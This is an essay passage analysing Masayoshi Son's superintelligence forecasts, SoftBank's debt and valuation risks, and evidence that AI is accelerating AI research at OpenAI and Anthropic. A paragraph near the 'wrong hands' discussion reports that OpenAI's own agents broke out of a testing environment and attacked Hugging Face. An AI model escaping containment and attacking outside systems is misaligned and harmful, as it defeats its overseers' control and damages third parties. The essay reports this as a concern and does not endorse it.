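Son takes this to mean that the share price does not yet reflect what SoftBank owns, but there are less flattering explanations. The NAV figures are before tax, and SoftBank could hardly sell most of Arm without driving down the price. OpenAI's shares have no market price. SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September 2026, in line with OpenAI's funding round of the previous February, in which SoftBank provided $30 billion of the $122 billion raised. Doubts about the OpenAI investment can't fully explain the gap, because it was slightly wider in June 2025, when SoftBank had a market value of about ¥14 trillion and a NAV of ¥31 trillion.

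Investors have been willing to lend to SoftBank, but they have charged heavily for the risk. In September 2026 it sold $11.1 billion of bonds, the largest sale on record by a company rated below investment grade. The dollar bonds pay between 8.625% and 9.75% a year, while similar SoftBank bonds in 2021 paid between 2.125% and 5.25%, according to *SoftBank raises $11.1bn in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (Reuters, in Gulf Times, 2026). Interest rates had risen generally since then, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, offered only 5.2% on a bond of similar length in August 2026.

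The annual cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default also rose, from about 2.8% of the amount insured in June to more than 4% in September. OpenAI and SB Energy, SoftBank's data-centre developer, had postponed stock-market listings that would have made it easier for SoftBank to raise cash. Mark Chapman of the research firm CreditSights calculated that Arm and OpenAI made up three quarters of SoftBank's assets and warned that the company's cash flow was under strain. S&P, which rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade, was less worried about the postponed OpenAI listing because Arm's shares had done so well. The Japanese agency JCR rates SoftBank higher, at A, but with a negative outlook.

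SoftBank's LTV was 15.9% at the end of September, well under its limit. The final payment to OpenAI the next day would raise it to about 18%. A fall of about 30% in the value of SoftBank's holdings would then push the ratio to 25%, and a fall of about half would push it to 35%. A 30% fall is quite possible, since Arm's shares lost 23% in five weeks in the summer of 2026. SoftBank also calculates the ratio favourably, leaving out loans secured on particular shareholdings and half of certain bonds that resemble equity. Including all of these would have raised the June 2026 figure from 13.0% to about 18.5%.

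The borrowing has also reduced earnings. Financing costs for April to September 2026 were ¥791 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. SoftBank lost ¥1.1 trillion from July to September, after a profit of ¥2.5 trillion in the same quarter of 2025. Kageyama (2026) noted in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* that its shares had lost about a third of their value in a year. On 20 November they fell by as much as 16.6% during a wider sell-off of technology shares (EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026)).

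### The bubble dispute

David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, told Reuters that SoftBank used to spread its bets over many numbers at roulette and was now playing red or black, to "either lose everything or gain everything". He also accused it of using the excitement about AI to seek very high valuations for businesses with low revenue, such as SB Energy. Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors advised clients to bet against SoftBank's shares. Son had earlier put $16 billion into WeWork before it went bankrupt.

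Son has called talk of a bubble "blasphemy against AI". He gave a better answer in his 2026 letter, where he argued that people also dismissed the early internet as overvalued or a passing fashion, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft went on to reshape whole industries. He added that anyone who could travel back in time would invest in them.

The comparison also supports his critics. The internet transformed the economy, but internet shares still went through a bubble. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value between 1999 and 2001, and SoftBank lost about 99% after its peak in 2000. People who bought Amazon near the top and held on eventually made a great deal of money, but those who had borrowed to buy it might have had to sell long before then. Son could be right about AI and still be wrong about what SoftBank should pay for it in 2026, or how much it should borrow.

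Because SoftBank has borrowed money, when superintelligence arrives matters to it almost as much as whether it arrives. All the bonds SoftBank sold in September 2026 fall due by 2034. If the timetable in the 2025 letter is right, SoftBank would have to repay or refinance them before the profits Son described had fully arrived. If superintelligence comes in 2028, as he now predicts, repayment should be much easier, provided OpenAI is among the companies that profit from it.

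## How outsiders judged the forecast, and how AI progress compares

Journalists mostly judged Son's forecast by his record as an investor. After the SoftBank World speech of October 2023, Colquhoun (2023) wrote in *Awakening the AGI God* that some people would see Son as a visionary and others as a fool. Son had lost $70 billion of a $78 billion fortune in the dot-com crash, and he was a billionaire mainly because of Alibaba. Daniel (2024) gave a similar account in *Billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence* after the shareholder meeting of June 2024, adding that Son's Vision Fund business had lost $27 billion in one year and $32 billion in the next before returning to profit. In June 2026, Constellation Research found "a dash of delusion" in Son's performance but said he might be right.

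Son's investment record is weak evidence for or against his forecast. His gain on Alibaba and his loss on WeWork depended on picking a company and a price, which has little to do with knowing when machines will surpass human intelligence. His past predictions about technology are a better guide, and Reuters judged those mixed.

Colquhoun also compared Son's forecast with the views of people closer to the technology. Rene Haas, who runs Arm and sits on SoftBank's board, expected AGI only within his lifetime. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, had told a US Senate hearing that "uncontrollable" AGI was science fiction. Colquhoun used the remark to cast doubt on AGI in general, though Dally was talking about whether people would stay in control. The programmer John Carmack, whose start-up was working on AGI, aimed for a prototype with "signs of life" around 2030. Max Tegmark, a scientist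 who had helped organise an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, said many people expected "God-like" AI in about three years. That was sooner than Son's ten years, but the forecast has since failed.

### The conflict of interest

Son profits if people believe his forecast, because SoftBank owns most of Arm and about 13% of OpenAI, and both are worth more if investors expect superintelligence soon. He could not have made his 2023 forecasts to promote OpenAI, because SoftBank had not yet invested in it, but he made some before and some after Arm's stock-market listing that September. The Next Web complained that Son dismisses counterarguments, and quoted him calling people who talk of a bubble "not smart enough, period".

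The usual reply, that Son would also lose money if he were wrong, holds for only part of the forecast. Few investors would lose as much if AI disappointed, and SoftBank's choice to borrow instead of selling shares suggests that he is sincere, though sincere people are often wrong. But SoftBank's investments could pay off with AI far short of superintelligence, so they give him a reason to be right about demand for AI and hardly any reason to be careful about the number in his forecast.

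### What Son thinks could go wrong

Son has acknowledged since 2023 that AI could be dangerous, but he usually means that dangerous people could use it. In that year's letter, published by SoftBank Group, he wrote that abuse of unconstrained AI could have "devastating consequences" and that the world needed rules to prevent it. He also feared that too much caution would lead to over-regulation. He argued that AI's ability to reason would make it possible to ensure that it operated safely and served only peaceful ends. This does not follow, since an AI that reasons well is better at pursuing any goal, including a harmful one.

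Son came closer to discussing a danger from AI itself in 2025, when he wrote in a letter published by SoftBank Group that an AI more capable than people could pose significant risks if it lacked empathy. He added that he did not believe AI was "that foolish", because humanity had created and nurtured it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disagrees with that reasoning. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an essay in which Pachocki called modern AI "grown more than designed" and wrote that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default".

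In December 2025 Son told South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, that superintelligence would treat people much as people treat their pets. "We try to make them happy," he said, and he assured Lee that AI would not eat people because it does not eat protein. RTÉ reported that Lee laughed and replied that he was now "a bit concerned". Lee asked whether superintelligence could win the Nobel Prize in Literature, which the South Korean writer Han Kang had won the year before. Son thought it would, and Lee said he did not find that desirable. According to Financial News' *Masayoshi Son* (2025), Lee already thought it likely that superintelligence would win the scientific prizes. Lee did not dispute the forecast, and he told Son at the same meeting that he wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

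The comparison with pets is less comforting than Son intended. Owners decide where their animals live, whether they breed and sometimes when they die. People also do a lot of harm when they take land from wild animals they don't want to eat, and an AI that doesn't need protein would still need land and electricity.

Son had warned of misuse three years before he gave a sharper warning in Kyoto on 4 October 2026. He said superintelligence could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands and that countries had to build trust in order to control it. His appeal for countries to stop fighting one another and face the threat together was newer. *Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bloomberg called the remark about danger uncharacteristic. A Chinese account by 卜, *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*, also presented it as a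 sharp break with his optimism and linked it to recent security breaches by AI models.

Kahn reports that a swarm of OpenAI's own agents broke out of a testing environment that summer and attacked the company Hugging Face. No criminal or hostile state was directing them, so "the wrong hands" is a poor description of what went wrong. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI follow human intentions, well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In an interview summarised by nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), Son argued instead for speeding AI up and trusting technology and ethical guidance to deal with the problems. If OpenAI follows Pachocki's advice, superintelligence could arrive later than Son predicted, even if it is technically possible by his date.

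### Other people's dates

Son's dates for AGI were unusually early in 2023 but no longer are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, then the largest of its kind, conducted in the month of Son's SoftBank World speech. As a group, the respondents saw a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Son's date of 2033 was 14 years earlier than the respondents' 50% date, and he was predicting something far more powerful.

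In June 2024, Son expected AGI between 2027 and 2029, and some leading figures in AI now give similar dates. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

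These forecasts are for AGI, which makes Son's new date for ASI look more extreme. He expects superintelligence by mid-2028, around the time Hassabis expects AI to match people. If both are right, AI would have to go from human level to far beyond it within a few months. In 2024, Son himself allowed five to seven years for that step.

Forecasts of fast AI progress have done well recently. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Professional-grade forecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Son's position is most like that of the company leaders,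 so their record is a reason to make his dates slightly later, but not to dismiss them. However, predicting next year's test scores or revenue almost correctly is much easier than predicting when an intellect beyond all human experience will exist.

### Whether models already design models

Son shortened his forecast to two years after hearing at OpenAI that "a model is designing" a future model. Quartz reported that OpenAI, when asked about this in June 2026, would not discuss unreleased models. A spokesperson instead pointed to GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a programming model released in February. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described it as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The development team had used early versions to diagnose training runs, oversee deployment and evaluate test results. These tasks helped build the model but did not include designing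 it, so the example does not confirm Son's claim.

The companies also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. In a policy proposal that month, OpenAI said existing systems showed "early signs" of it, meaning that AI was speeding up AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and states that "we are not there yet". Son's argument requires something close to Anthropic's version, because it depends on people no longer limiting how fast models improve.

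In September, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, though a day of an agent's work may produce less than a day of a researcher's. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI is aiming to have an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions by March 2028. If it meets that date, superintelligence would have to follow within about three months for Son's forecast to hold.

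Anthropic's evidence is the most detailed that either company has published. Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude is already superhuman at some experiments with a fixed goal. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make a small training program run four times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, averaged a speed-up of about 52 times.

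Choosing what to investigate is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers took 129 moments at which a colleague had led a research session off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, rated the model's suggestion better than the person's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On a separate set of 127 moments where the person had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one and closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

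### How much faster research has become

Both companies have an interest in looking advanced, so an outside check is valuable. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

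METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

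Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. But Anthropic does not seem to have been exaggerating. In a public document in August, it said that AI was not yet speeding up its progress by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The result surprised specialists too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

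Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument runs as follows:

- Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra's own range is two to three times.
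- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would be late 2027, even earlier than Son's date.

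The same model also shows what could limit progress. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If people still do the 5% of research that consists of choosing directions, and AI does the rest instantly, research labour reaches its limit of 20 times its old productivity. On Cotra's assumptions, algorithms would then improve about 4.5 times as fast as before (the square root of 20), and overall progress would be less than three times its old rate. An explosive rise by 2028 therefore requires AI to choose directions too, and the evidence from both companies is weakest on that point.

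### From faster research to superintelligence

The length of tasks that AI can complete gives a rough way to compare its progress with Son's dates. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours. Two more years of doubling every four months would raise that to about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. That 64-fold increase would be a huge advance, but it is far short of Son's 10,000.

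METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed is not enough to close the gap, because the change from seven months to four probably reflects some of the same acceleration. Research would have to keep speeding up to close it. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If so, ASI in 2028 is possible, but automating the work of today's researchers is not the same as surpassing them 10,000-fold.

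The ten-year forecast requires much less. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete went back to doubling every seven months, it would grow 10,000-fold by the first half of 2034.

Neither calculation shows that such an AI would be superintelligent in Son's sense, because task length cannot measure work that no person could do. The studies at OpenAI and Anthropic have the same limit, since they measure code, effort, test scores and agreement with a judge. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score near the maximum. The benchmarks may therefore stop showing improvement well before AI reaches the level Son describes.

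The trend could also end. Anthropic lists possible causes, including diminishing returns from larger models, a shortage of chips or electricity, and a need for a kind of research judgement that more computing power cannot produce. It thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far.
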